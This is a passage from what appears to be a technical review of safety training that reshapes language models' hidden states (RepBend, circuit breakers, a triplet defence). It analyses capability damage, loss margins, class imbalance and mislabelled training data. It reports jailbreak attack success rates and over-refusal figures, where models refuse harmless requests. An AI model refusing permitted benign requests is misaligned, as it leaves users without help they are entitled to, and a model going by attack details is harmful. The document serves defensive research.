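| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA (written answers) | 60.8 → 62.7 | 46.4 → 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 → 64.9 | 63.7 → 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 44.5 → 41.0 | 41.8 → 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA (written answers) | 81.4 → 78.3 | 54.2 → 50.3 |
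| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.2 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 58.8 |

The 24-point gap on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance. Yousefpour and colleagues' scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they used 200 questions. With that many questions, a score of 73% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Simko and colleagues' scores are consistent with the full test set of 1,319 questions.

Circuit breakers scored 75.4% on the same GSM8K test and the triplet defence 74.3%, so their evaluation was not unusually hard for retrained models either. RepBend itself did well on Mistral-7B. The damage is therefore specific to the published RepBend version of Llama-3-8B, or to how that model responds to this evaluation.

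In one failed answer, to a question about insects in a garden, the model begins the calculation correctly and then breaks off into repeated fragments such as "illetill". It fails in much the same way on a question about a hunter who killed wolves and cougars. Yousefpour and colleagues show the same fragments in RepBend's responses to harmful requests, where garbled text is an acceptable result. They counted only 3 garbled responses to 320 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B and expected the problem to be worse on Mistral-7B, which they thought needed heavier bending. On the mathematics problems, it was worse on Llama-3-8B.

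The disruption meant for harmful text thus seems to occur during ordinary calculations. This would also explain why multiple-choice scores held up. A multiple-choice test can compare the probabilities of given answers, so a model can do well on it even if its own text breaks down after a few dozen words. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, RepBend scored 41.0%, compared with 36.2% for the original model.

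It does not explain why Yousefpour and colleagues saw no such breakdown, because their GSM8K evaluation also requires written calculations. The two groups used different evaluation software, and their prompts may have differed in the worked examples or in the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. Such differences have little effect on the original model, which scores about the same in both evaluations. They may affect the RepBend model more, because RepBend's retain loss protects only text that resembles its benign training data. The published model could also come from a different training run than the paper's, and because the push is unlimited, small differences between runs can grow. Running both evaluations on the same copy of the model would distinguish these explanations.

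Part of the gap on TruthfulQA probably comes from scoring. Yousefpour and colleagues list separate judge models for truthfulness and informativeness, and even the original Llama-3-8B scores 14 points higher in their evaluation. But a fall from 46.4% to 2.1% under the same scoring method is still a real loss.

The damage alone does not show that the unlimited push caused it. Llama-3-8B trained for 50% more steps than Mistral-7B, which is consistent with the push doing more damage the longer it runs, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

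### A RepBend-like loss with a margin

The closest thing to a test is A2, a model from the retraining experiments of Simko and colleagues. It was trained with the triplet defence, but without the push between benign states and the harmful mean. A2 therefore resembles RepBend, except that its push on harmful states has a margin of 1,500.

The loss for benign text, $\max(0,\, d(h_B, h'_B) + 500)$, also contains a margin, in this case 500. This loss is never below 500, so the margin only adds a constant.

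| Llama-3-8B | RepBend (published model) | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the push | none | margin of 1,500 |
| Distance used for the push | Euclidean | Euclidean and cosine |
| Weight of the push | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weight of the KL term | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Training steps | 450 | 1,100 |
| GSM8K | 49.1% | 73.8% |
| TruthfulQA (written answers) | 2.1% | 45.3% |
| Successful attacks on input vectors (StrongREJECT) | 16 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

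A2 kept almost all of the original model's abilities, even though it trained for more than twice as many steps at the same learning rate and batch size. This supports Simko and colleagues' claim that a margin lets researchers choose the number of steps without worrying about divergence.

They also say that A2 resists every attack better than RepBend, but this depends on the judge. The HarmBench judge counted 32 successful input-vector attacks against A2 and 30 against RepBend. StrongREJECT counted one successful GCG attack against A2 and none against RepBend.

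The comparison cannot show that the margin preserved the model's abilities, because too many other things changed with it. The KL term, which protects the model's predictions on benign text, has almost four times as much weight relative to the push in A2, and that alone might have prevented the garbled calculations. A clean test would be to train with the same loss, with and without the margin, and measure GSM8K accuracy after several different numbers of steps.

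### The size of the triplet defence's margins

It is also unclear whether A2 or the full triplet defence ever reaches its margin. Until a harmful state reaches the margin, the loss pushes it exactly as it would with no margin. Simko and colleagues do not report how far the states moved or how many texts reached zero loss. If few did, the margin had little effect and the better scores need another explanation.

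The cosine part of their mixed distance can cover at most 2 of the 1,500, and it also contributes little to the gradient. For a hidden state $h'$ at an angle $\theta$ from its original direction, the two parts push with strengths

$$\text{Euclidean: } 1, \qquad\qquad \text{cosine: } \frac{\sin\theta}{\|h'\|}.$$

If the state has a length of 50, the gradient from the cosine part is at most a fiftieth as large as the gradient from the Euclidean part, and it shrinks further as the state grows longer. Simko and colleagues mixed the two so that both angle and length would count, but with equal weights, length matters far more.

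The paper does not specify how it combines distances over tokens and layers, and the meaning of the margin depends on this. A conversation of 500 tokens has 6,000 hidden states in the 12 layers that the method uses. The movement needed to produce a total distance of 1,500 could be any of the following:

| How the distances are combined | Movement per hidden state |
|---|---|
| Average over all states | 1,500 |
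| One Euclidean distance over all the numbers together | 19 |
| Sum over all states | 0.25 |

If the loss used a sum or a single joint distance, long texts would also reach the margin more easily than short ones, because they contain more hidden states.

A Euclidean margin may also need adjusting for each model, because the typical length of hidden states can differ between models. An angle of 90 degrees means the same thing at any length. Simko and colleagues used the same margins for Mistral-7B as for Llama-3-8B. Mistral-7B kept its abilities but remained easier to attack, and they suggest it may need its own settings.

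### Longer hidden states under circuit breakers

The circuit breaker loss only pushes harmful states to rotate away from their original direction, up to 90 degrees. Yet Zou and colleagues found that these states often became much longer too.

Researchers compared the hidden states of models with and without circuit breakers on a few harmful answers, supplying the opening words of each. In Llama-3-8B, the directions and lengths of the states hardly changed at layer 5, as expected, since training targets layers 10 and 20. At layer 20 the states grew much longer, often before the model had generated any words. At layer 10 they changed direction but did not always grow longer. In one example on Mistral-7B, the states changed direction only slightly, but those in later layers grew much longer.

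Hidden states may grow because one way to turn a vector is to add another at right angles to it. Adding a vector of equal length turns the original by 45 degrees, while adding one ten times as long turns it by 84 degrees and makes it about ten times as long. Training could instead cancel the original direction and reach 90 degrees without growth, but the loss doesn't favour either solution. Zou and colleagues did not investigate which one their models learned.

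This growth is less dangerous than RepBend's. The cosine push weakens as a state gets longer and stops at 90 degrees, whereas RepBend's push stays constant. The retain loss also limits the length of benign states, because it uses Euclidean distance. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers preserved the GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores in the same evaluation where RepBend's dropped so much, so longer harmful states do not necessarily damage a model's abilities.

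The extra length may even help the defence. Each later layer adds a correction to the state, and if the state is ten times as long as usual, a correction of normal size changes its direction much less. This makes it harder for the later layers to steer the model back to a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues also suggest using the changes in hidden states as an alarm, so that a system could stop a garbled answer and tell the user that the request was flagged as harmful.

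## Class imbalance

A training set is imbalanced when some classes have many more examples than others. Contrastive losses are sensitive to this because they compare examples in pairs, and the number of same-class pairs grows roughly with the square of the class size. Suppose a face dataset holds 100 photographs of Ana and 5 of Ben. Ana's photographs form 4,950 same-person pairs, while Ben's form 10. A loss that counts every pair equally gives Ana's pairs 495 times as much total weight as Ben's, although she has only 20 times as many photographs.

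The same arithmetic applies to dissimilar pairs. Two people with 100 photographs each form 10,000 dissimilar pairs, while two people with 5 photographs each form 25. Leaving the two rare people mixed together adds almost nothing to the total loss, so training does little to separate them. Frequent classes spread out, and rare ones are crowded into the remaining space. A face recognition system trained this way would be most likely to confuse the people with the fewest training photographs.

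Engineers can correct for this when they build the batches. If each batch has four images per person, as in Hermans and colleagues, each person contributes six similar pairs. The supervised contrastive loss also corrects for part of the problem by averaging over each anchor's positives. Each photograph then counts once as an anchor, so Ana's weight falls from 495 times Ben's to 20 times.

### Two classes, one of them rare

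*A Tale of Two Classes* (Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues, 2025) is the vision study closest to the split between harmful and benign text. It tested the supervised contrastive loss on seven image datasets with two classes each. Four were medical, with a minority share between 4% and 37%. The other three came from a collection of nature photographs: oaks against a varied order of other flowering plants, bees against wasps, and hoofed mammals against carnivores. For these three, the researchers set the minority share and kept the total number of images fixed. The plant dataset had 11,197 photographs, so the minority class had about 5,600 when the classes were balanced, 559 at a 5% share and 111 at 1%.

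After contrastive training, they froze the network and trained one linear layer on top of it, using a small balanced set. The test set was also balanced, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the accuracy on plants.

| Training loss | Minority share 50% | Minority share 5% | Minority share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 81.1% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 93.7% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
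| Supervised Minority | not applicable | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| Supervised Prototypes | 95.1% | 88.7% | 83.4% |

The baseline is a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, with each class weighted by the inverse of its frequency. This weighting corrects for imbalance, and the standard contrastive loss has no such correction. The contrastive loss does far better than the baseline on balanced data, but slightly worse when the minority class is 5% or 1% of the data. Its embeddings had gathered in one small region with the two classes mixed together, which two new metrics in the paper detect and older ones miss. This is close to total collapse, and it happened even though the labels were correct and the loss pushes the classes apart.

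The paper gives two figures for the minority share below which the contrastive loss falls behind. The main text puts it at around 20% and cites the supplement, but the supplement puts it between 10% and 7.5%, averaged over the three nature datasets. The supplement is probably right, since it describes the measured curves directly. The medical results fit either figure. With 21% fractures, the contrastive loss beat weighted cross-entropy (84.8 against 79.8, where guessing scores 50), and with 4% heart attacks it lost (61.9 against 72.4).

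### What the two fixes change

*Supervised Minority* keeps the pull between images of the rare class but drops it for the common class, where it pulls each image only towards an altered copy of itself, such as a cropped or recoloured version. *Supervised Prototypes* places two fixed points at opposite ends of the sphere, one for each class. It pulls each image towards its class's point only until the cosine between them reaches 0.5, so images within a class can still differ.

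Most of the 37.5-point drop between the balanced set and the 5% set comes from the standard loss rather than from a shortage of minority photographs. Supervised Minority reached 89.8% with the same 559 minority photographs, so scarcity can account for only a few of those points.

In another experiment on the insect photographs, with a minority share of 5%, Mildenberger and colleagues varied how much of the pull within the majority class they kept. Accuracy was 84.1% with none of it, 83.6% with 30%, 80.5% with 90%, 63.8% with 99% and 62.6% with all of it. The images were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the collapse comes from pulling the whole majority together.

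Balancing the classes before training worked badly. With a classifier in place of the contrastive loss, and with the minority class making up 1% of the plant photographs, discarding majority photographs until the classes were the same size gave 58.7%, because only about 220 photographs remained. Repeating the minority photographs instead gave 50.0%, no better than guessing.

### Why a large majority weakens the gradient

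Mildenberger and colleagues also give a proof about the start of training, when the embeddings nearly coincide. In a randomly initialized network of the kind they used, the embeddings of different images have an average cosine similarity of about 0.998.

The supervised contrastive loss is lowest for an anchor when the positives split all of the anchor's similarity equally. Suppose the batch contains 100 other examples, all about equally similar to the anchor, so that each has a 1% share. If 50 are positives, each positive's share should rise to 2%, and the loss pushes hard toward that. If 95 are positives, each share only needs to rise to about 1.05%, so the loss pushes very little, even though the network cannot yet tell the classes apart.

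Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between any two embeddings, and $w_i$ the anchor's embedding before the network scales it to length 1. Leaving out terms that shrink faster than $\varepsilon$, the bound is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w_i}\right\| \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\tau\,\|w_i\|}\left(1-\frac{|P(i)|}{|A(i)|}\right).$$

The bracketed term is the share of negatives in the batch. For an anchor from the majority class, it is 0.5 when the classes are balanced, 0.05 when the minority share is 5%, and 0.01 when it is 1%. For an anchor from a small minority class, it is close to 1, but such anchors are few. With a minority share of $p$, the average over all anchors is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.5, 0.095 and 0.02 in these three cases. So the limit on the average gradient drops to about a fifth of its balanced value at a 5% minority share, and to about a twenty-fifth at 1%.

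The main text describes the gradient as bounded by the inverse of the number of positives, but the formula depends on their share. Doubling the batch doubles the number of positives and leaves their share almost unchanged. The bound therefore doesn't explain the paper's finding that larger batches made the results worse. An upper bound on the gradient also shows only that training starts slowly, not that it ends in collapse.

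The assumption about the starting point matters most for language models. The same type of network, once trained on ordinary photographs, gives embeddings of different images an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. With embeddings that far apart, the full version of the bound is too large to limit anything. Safety training also starts from a trained model, so applying the proof to it requires a separate check of how close together the hidden states are.

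### Equal batches and separate targets in safety training

Harmful text is rare in ordinary conversation, but researchers can use a language model to write as many harmful examples as a training set needs, which they can't do with photographs of a rare disease. The triplet defence uses 10,000 harmful texts and 10,000 harmless ones.

The training procedures also balance the classes. At each step, Simko and colleagues sample the same number of harmful and benign texts and average the loss for each class separately. Circuit breaker training also draws a batch from each set at every step. If the benign set were ten times larger, the mix at each step would stay the same, but the harmful texts would be repeated more often. The weights on the two losses therefore determine how much each class influences training, as class sizes do elsewhere, and the circuit breaker schedule strongly favours harmful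 text at first.

A more basic difference is that the collapse in the image experiments came from pulling all members of the majority class towards one another, whereas a retain loss does not pull benign states together, however many there are. The triplet defence resembles Supervised Minority, since it pulls the harmful states together and gives each benign state a separate target. RMU, circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defence therefore lack the mechanism that Mildenberger and colleagues identified, and an unequal number of harmful and benign texts should not introduce it.

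The class imbalance problem could recur in detectors that use a standard contrastive loss on both classes. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for jailbreaks in 11 languages on 2,232 benign and 1,239 jailbreak prompts. Their loss pulls together jailbreaks with similar intent across languages, and a separate classification loss gives more weight to the underrepresented examples. The detector reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and 97.1% on languages missing from its training data. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags.) But the imbalance may have been too mild to need correcting. Jailbreaks make up 36% of this dataset, and on chest X-rays with 35% pneumonia cases, the uncorrected contrastive loss did slightly better than weighted cross-entropy.

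### Changing the ratio in ordinary fine-tuning

Experiments that vary the amount of safety data use ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on text without directly constraining its hidden states. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems mixed with different proportions of safety examples. Lower attack success rates generally came with more over-refusal. A small number of examples from one safety dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to the few kinds of risk in those examples.

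Changing the weight of the harmful examples has a similar effect to changing their number, but keeps the same variety of texts. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful requests with refusals, and on 200 plainly benign and 100 boundary-safe requests with helpful answers, then repeated the training with half the weight on the harmful requests.

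| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full weight on harmful requests | Half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 516 harmful requests | 11 | 63 |
| Unsafe answers to 100 requests from JailbreakBench | 4 | 14 |
| Boundary-safe requests answered, OKTest (300) | 277 | 290 |
| Boundary-safe requests answered, XSTest (225) | 202 | 202 |

The trade-off is poor because the model answered 13 more of the 300 OKTest requests and no more of those in XSTest, while unsafe answers to the larger harmful set rose almost sixfold. Using equal numbers of harmful and benign requests also doesn't guarantee that both influence the model equally. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful requests, which all lead to refusals, resemble one another and so add up, while those from benign requests point in many directions.

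The choice of benign examples can matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca with 248 benign examples built around the phrases that had come to trigger refusals. The smaller set gave a better balance of safety and usefulness. The ratio of harmful to benign texts is therefore not very informative without knowing how close the benign texts are to the harmful ones.

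Some developers choose an unequal ratio on purpose. *FalseReject* (2025) used 90% general-purpose data and 10% safety data to train models to refuse less often. A contrastive loss might work poorly at that ratio, which is near the crossover in the image experiments, but ordinary fine-tuning does not pull examples of the same class together.

### A memory bank with equal halves

Chen and colleagues also train with a contrastive loss, which does correct for class sizes. The loss separates the last-layer hidden states of harmful requests from those of boundary-safe requests, as one part of a larger method against over-refusal. Their graphics card processes only one text at a time, so they compare each text with a memory bank, a store of hidden states from recent texts.

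The bank has two queues of 64 hidden states, one for each class. A new state replaces the oldest in its own queue, and the loss compares each text with every state in both queues. The training set has twice as many harmful requests as boundary-safe ones, so a single queue of 128 would contain about 85 harmful states and 43 boundary-safe ones. With two queues, the loss compares each text with 64 states from each class.

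Equal queues balance the comparisons but not the anchors. Harmful texts serve as anchors twice as often as boundary-safe texts, so they still account for two thirds of the contrastive loss. The smaller class also refills its queue more slowly. On average, the boundary-safe queue reaches back about 80 updates of the model and the harmful queue about 40, so the loss compares new states with boundary-safe states from an older version of the model. Neither effect is likely to be large at a ratio of two to one. Chen and colleagues tested the method only with the entire contrastive loss removed, so we can't tell from their test how much the equal queues contribute.

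### Rare kinds of harm

A dataset with equal numbers of harmful and benign texts can still be unbalanced within the harmful half. Suppose that 2% of the harmful texts concern cybercrime. The rerouting loss of circuit breakers averages over all harmful texts, and each text contributes at most 1 to the average. If training made all the other harmful states orthogonal to their original directions but left the cybercrime states unchanged, the loss would be only 0.02, and training would appear almost complete.

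The triplet defence adds a second problem. Its target for harmful text is the batch mean. If a batch has 16 harmful texts, 72% of batches contain nothing about cybercrime, so the common kinds of harm determine the mean. This resembles the Ana and Ben example, except that the rare class goes unnoticed because it shares a label with the common ones.

Whether class imbalance does damage depends on how well training on one kind of harm carries over to others. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful data into six categories, trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. On Llama-3-8B, each model resisted attacks best in the category it had trained on. Protection in the other categories depended largely on their similarity to the training data. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over better than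 training on a narrow one like cybercrime. On Mistral-7B, the choice of category mattered less.

This experiment comes close to showing that the failure recurs in Llama-3-8B, because the matching weakness appeared when the training data changed. But it tests only the extreme case, in which five of the six categories are missing. A category with a 2% share might be enough to protect the model, just as a few Aegis examples were enough in ordinary fine-tuning. The broad categories may also have done better because they contained more examples. To settle this, researchers would have to shrink one category step by step, keep the total number of examples fixed, and attack the model in that category each time.

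Language is another possible source of imbalance. Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages and did not find that attacks succeeded more often in rarer ones. But the original models already complied less often in those languages, and circuit breakers reduced the success rate by a smaller proportion there. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 24.8% to 3.3% in Mandarin (an 87% reduction) and from 16.2% to 5.0% in Guarani (69%). On Mistral-7B, it fell by 85% in Mandarin and 59% in Thai. This would fit a defence that learned mostly from English and other common languages, but translation errors could also explain it.

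### One harmful request in a thousand

Balanced training data creates a mismatch of its own, because the requests a deployed model receives are not balanced. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. A safeguard that misclassifies 5% of each class would stop 950 of the harmful requests and let 50 through. It would also block about 50,000 of the 999,000 benign requests, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

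This tends not to show up on test sets. In the four that Qiu and Li used for their detector, between 52% and 63% of the examples are harmful. If the same safeguard, with the same error rates, ran on a test set with 53% harmful requests, about 96% of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

The measurements for circuit breakers allow a rougher but more realistic estimate. Over-refusal on Llama-3-8B rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, which would mean about 40,000 more refusals over 999,000 benign requests. When Zou and colleagues sent harmful requests without any attack, the share that obtained a harmful answer fell from 12.4% to 1.2%, or by 112 per 1,000 requests. Circuit breakers would therefore refuse about 360 more benign requests for each harmful answer they prevented. If all 1,000 harmful requests came with attacks as effective as the average in those tests, circuit breakers would prevent about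 340 harmful answers, with roughly 120 more benign requests refused for each.

These figures are uncertain because the 6.2% comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 8%. Whether it is acceptable for this many harmless questions to fail depends on the harm being prevented. Someone whose harmless question fails can usually rephrase it, and one set of weapon instructions could outweigh many thousands of such failures. The same failure rate would be hard to justify for preventing insults or mild misinformation.

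An operator can adjust a separate detector to the real mix of requests after training, but retrained hidden states have no equivalent setting. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a 90% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one request in a thousand is harmful in practice, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a chance of just under 1%, and the operator can raise the detector's threshold accordingly.

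## False negatives and wrong labels

Balancing the classes helps little if the labels are wrong. In metric learning, a *false negative* is a pair of examples that the loss pushes apart even though they belong together. This can happen when a network that learns without labels randomly picks one photograph of Ana as a negative for another. It can also happen when a search engine's training data counts a passage as irrelevant only because no annotator read it, or when an annotator puts Ben's name on a photograph of Ana.

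In safety training, the corresponding error is a benign text in the harmful set, because the loss then pushes its hidden states away from positions they should keep. The opposite error, a harmful text in the benign set, makes the retain loss preserve a harmful answer.

### Random negatives from the anchor's own class

Without labels, the usual method takes an altered copy of the anchor as the positive and random other images as negatives. If there are ten equally common classes, a tenth of those negatives belong to the anchor's own class. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were more accurate when every negative came from a different class than the anchor. The paper also introduced a way to correct the loss for same-class negatives without knowing the classes.

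The correction subtracts what the false negatives should contribute on average. Let $\rho$ be the share of the data in the anchor's class, $N$ the number of negatives and $\tau$ the temperature. Write $p = \exp(s/\tau)$ for the positive, where $s$ is its cosine similarity to the anchor, and $n_i$ for the same quantity for negative $i$. The standard loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{p}{p+\sum_i n_i},$$

and the debiased loss replaces the sum over negatives with

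$$\max\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i - N\rho\,p}{1-\rho},\; N e^{-1/\tau}\right).$$

The second argument is the lowest value the sum could have, and it keeps the logarithm defined.

In an example with ten negatives, ten classes and a temperature of 0.5, the positive has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor, so $p = 4.95$. Nine negatives have a cosine of 0 and contribute 1 each. The tenth is actually from the anchor's class, also has a cosine of 0.8, and contributes 4.95. The sum is 13.95, and the correction changes it to (13.95 − 10 × 0.1 × 4.95)/0.9 = 10, which is what ten true negatives with a cosine of 0 would give. The loss falls from 1.34 to 1.10.

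The corrected loss still doesn't identify which negative is false. The table gives the strength of each force on the similarities, without the common factor $1/\tau$.

| | Standard loss | Debiased loss | Ten true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull on the positive | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Push on the false negative | 0.26 | 0.37 | none |
| Net pull towards the anchor's class | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

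The debiased loss pushes the false negative away even harder than before, but compensates with a stronger pull on the positive. This works only on average. In 35% of random draws of ten negatives, none is false, and the correction then gives 5.6 when the correct value is 10.

On STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes, the change raised accuracy by 4.26%. On a set with 100 classes, where only about 1% of random negatives are false, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. The correction requires an estimate of $\rho$. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that Chuang and colleagues use one constant value, although real classes differ in size. *I-Con* (2025) argues that the corrected fraction is no longer a probability, and proposes building the uncertainty into the training targets instead.

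### Relevant passages that nobody labelled

Training data for search engines usually has far too few labels. MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Bing users and 8.8 million passages, marks an average of 1.1 passages per question as relevant. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) looked at the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 of these questions and judged about 70% of those passages to be correct or highly relevant. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked passage had no label, even though it explained that kilo means a thousand and mega a million.

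A random passage out of 8.8 million is almost never relevant to a given question, so random negatives are safe here. False negatives become a problem when engineers use the passages that a search ranks highest as hard negatives. Qu and colleagues measured the effect on search quality with MRR@10, which is 100 if the first relevant passage always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second.

| Negatives in training | MRR@10 |
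|---|---|
| Random passages | 33.3 |
| With top-ranked unmarked passages | 26.0 |
| With top-ranked unmarked passages, after filtering | 36.4 |

The filter was a slower model that reads the question and the passage together. Qu and colleagues kept a passage as a negative only if this model gave it a relevance score below 0.1 out of 1. They checked some of the model's confident labels by hand, and more than 90% were right. The filter probably also removed some difficult but true negatives, so the ten-point improvement may not come entirely from removing false ones. A filter that needs less compute is still in use. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) drops any candidate whose similarity to the query is at least 95% of the positive's.

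A filter discards false negatives, even though they are useful examples of relevant passages. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to find the false negatives and relabelled them as positives. According to *ARHN* (2026), which relabels negatives with open-source models, Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They measured nDCG@10, which scores how well a system orders its top ten results on a scale up to 100. Relabelling raised the scores of two retrieval models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on AIR-Bench, for which the models had no training data. Separately, leaving out 8 of the 15 training datasets raised the BEIR score by 1.0 point.

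### Wrong names in face datasets

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, estimated that face datasets with more than a million images typically have over 30% wrong labels. They distinguish *label flips*, where a photograph of one person in the dataset has another person's name, from *outliers*, which show none of the people in the dataset. When they added errors to a carefully cleaned set until 10%, 20% and 50% of it was wrong, flips reduced accuracy more than outliers did. In a separate experiment, accuracy also fell when they added flips while keeping the number of correct images fixed, so the harm does not come only from having fewer correct images.

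They also cleaned samples of two public datasets by hand. The table gives the share of faces that a network identified correctly among a million distractors. The network was trained with A-Softmax, a classification loss with a margin between people.

| Training data | Full dataset | Uncleaned sample | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 74.0% (8.6 million images) | 70.6% (3.7 million) | 73.5% (1.8 million) |
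| MegaFace | 67.0% (4.7 million images) | 63.1% (2.7 million) | 68.9% (1.5 million) |

Throwing out about half of each sample raised accuracy by three to six points. Wang and colleagues write that the cleaned samples beat the full datasets, but across the three losses they tried, this is true in only two of six comparisons, both on MegaFace. Still, the cleaned samples gave about the same accuracy as the full datasets with only a fifth to a third of the images. A-Softmax was the best of the three losses on clean data and the worst when many labels were flipped, so a loss that enforces a margin may be more sensitive to wrong labels.

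Small error rates matter too. *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017) found that networks performed clearly worse as the share of wrong labels in their training data rose from 0% to 2%, 5% and 10%. Triplets are especially vulnerable to wrong labels because each depends on three of them, so a 10% error rate affects about 27% of triplets. Searching for hard negatives makes this worse, since a photograph of Ana labelled as Ben will look like an extremely hard negative for Ana. Silva and colleagues warn that such searches can turn up mislabelled or poor pictures.

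Cleaned datasets can still contain wrong labels. MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, has 5.2 million images under 93,431 identities. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found 1,887 groups of identities that appeared to be the same person under two or more labels, affecting 3,850 identities, or about 4% of the total. When a person's photographs are split between labels, the loss pushes them away from one another. At this error rate, the splits mostly slowed training. Merging the labels let a network match the original accuracy in 21.8% fewer training steps but hardly changed the final accuracy (97.23% against 97.20%).

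### Where these errors can enter safety training

Circuit breakers and RMU can't sample false negatives, because neither compares two texts. RepBend compares harmful texts only to pull them together. In the triplet defence, the negative for a benign text is the mean of the texts labelled harmful, so false negatives arise only from wrong labels. Without labels, false negatives from random sampling would be a serious problem. *I-Con* notes that they matter most when there are few classes, and in a balanced set of harmful and benign texts, half of all random negatives would come from the anchor's own class. The instance term in CRAFT may produce such false negatives.

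Missing labels are a more realistic concern for the benign set. Simko and colleagues took their benign examples from UltraChat, which has more than 1.5 million dialogues, so the label "benign" comes from the source, much as an unmarked passage in MS MARCO counts as irrelevant by default. The retain loss would protect any harmful answer in the sample. The share of harmful answers is probably small, because they drew the dialogues at random. The 70% figure for MS MARCO, by contrast, came from passages that a search had selected because they were close to the question. Researchers who choose benign requests because they are close to harmful ones run a similar risk and should check those labels more carefully.

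Plain labelling errors can occur in either set. Zou and colleagues describe only one filter for their machine-written harmful examples, and it removes overlap with the test questions, not answers that turned out harmless. Under Simko and colleagues' definition, a useless answer to a dangerous question would also be mislabelled if it were in the harmful set. People and classifiers also disagree about what is harmful, as the eight evaluators did in the comparison of attack judges.

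The labelling procedure can also affect the error rate. Wang and colleagues asked volunteers to label faces by drawing a box around the target person, choosing one of three faces, or answering yes or no for a single face. The yes-or-no task was the fastest but gave the worst results when few false matches were acceptable, and annotators who spent longer on an image made fewer mistakes. Judging whether a text is harmful is usually a yes-or-no task too. But judging harm is different from judging identity, so these results are a reason to test the labelling procedure, not evidence that safety labels are equally bad.

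### What a few wrong labels do to hidden states

Suppose that 5% of the recipes in a training set are in the harmful half by mistake, and that the model can't tell them from the other 95%. Suppose also that the harmful and benign sets are the same size. Under RMU with a retain weight of 1, the average loss on recipes with original state $h$ is then proportional to

$$0.05\,\|x - c\,u\|^2 + 0.95\,\|x - h\|^2,$$

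where $x$ is their new state and $c\,u$ the random target. It is lowest when the recipes have moved 5% of the way to the target.

RepBend uses plain distances, which follow the majority label instead of averaging the labels as squared distances do. Moving the recipes by a distance $r$ raises the retain loss by 0.95 × r/2 and lowers the push term by only 0.05 × r/2 if the push weight is 0.5, so the recipes stay where they are, ignoring the other terms. Circuit breakers also use a plain distance in their retain loss, so once the weight of that loss has risen, a few wrong labels should have little effect on a common kind of benign text. A rare kind has less protection, because most of its few examples may happen to be mislabelled.

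The triplet defence has an additional weakness, because wrong labels also affect the harmful mean that every text in the batch is compared with. Let $e$ be the share of texts in the harmful set that are really benign. Let $\mu_H$ be the mean state of the truly harmful texts and $\mu_B$ that of benign texts, and assume that the mislabelled texts are typical benign ones. The expected harmful mean is then

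$$(1-e)\,\mu_H + e\,\mu_B \;=\; \mu_H + e\,(\mu_B - \mu_H).$$

So the mean shifts towards the benign texts by $e$ times the gap. (If $e$ is instead the share of all benign texts that carry the wrong label, and the true classes are equally large, the shift is $e/(1+e)$ times the gap. For 5%, that is 4.8%.)

In the earlier example, a benign state 600 from the harmful mean could drift by 100 before its loss rose above zero. If that state lies at $\mu_B$ and 5% of the harmful set is mislabelled, the distance shrinks to 570 and the permitted drift to 70. If one sixth of the set is mislabelled, the permitted drift falls to zero. This effect is modest, and it disappears if the gap is much larger than the margin of 500.

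The shift also varies from batch to batch. With 16 harmful texts per batch and a 5% error rate, 44% of batches contain no mislabelled text, 37% contain one, and 19% contain two or more. A single mislabelled text shifts the mean by a sixteenth of the gap.

The mislabelled texts themselves are affected far more, because the harmful triplet pushes them away from their original states with a margin of 1,500. If training moves them to the other harmful states, the mean stops shifting, but the model then treats those benign texts, and possibly others like them, as harmful.

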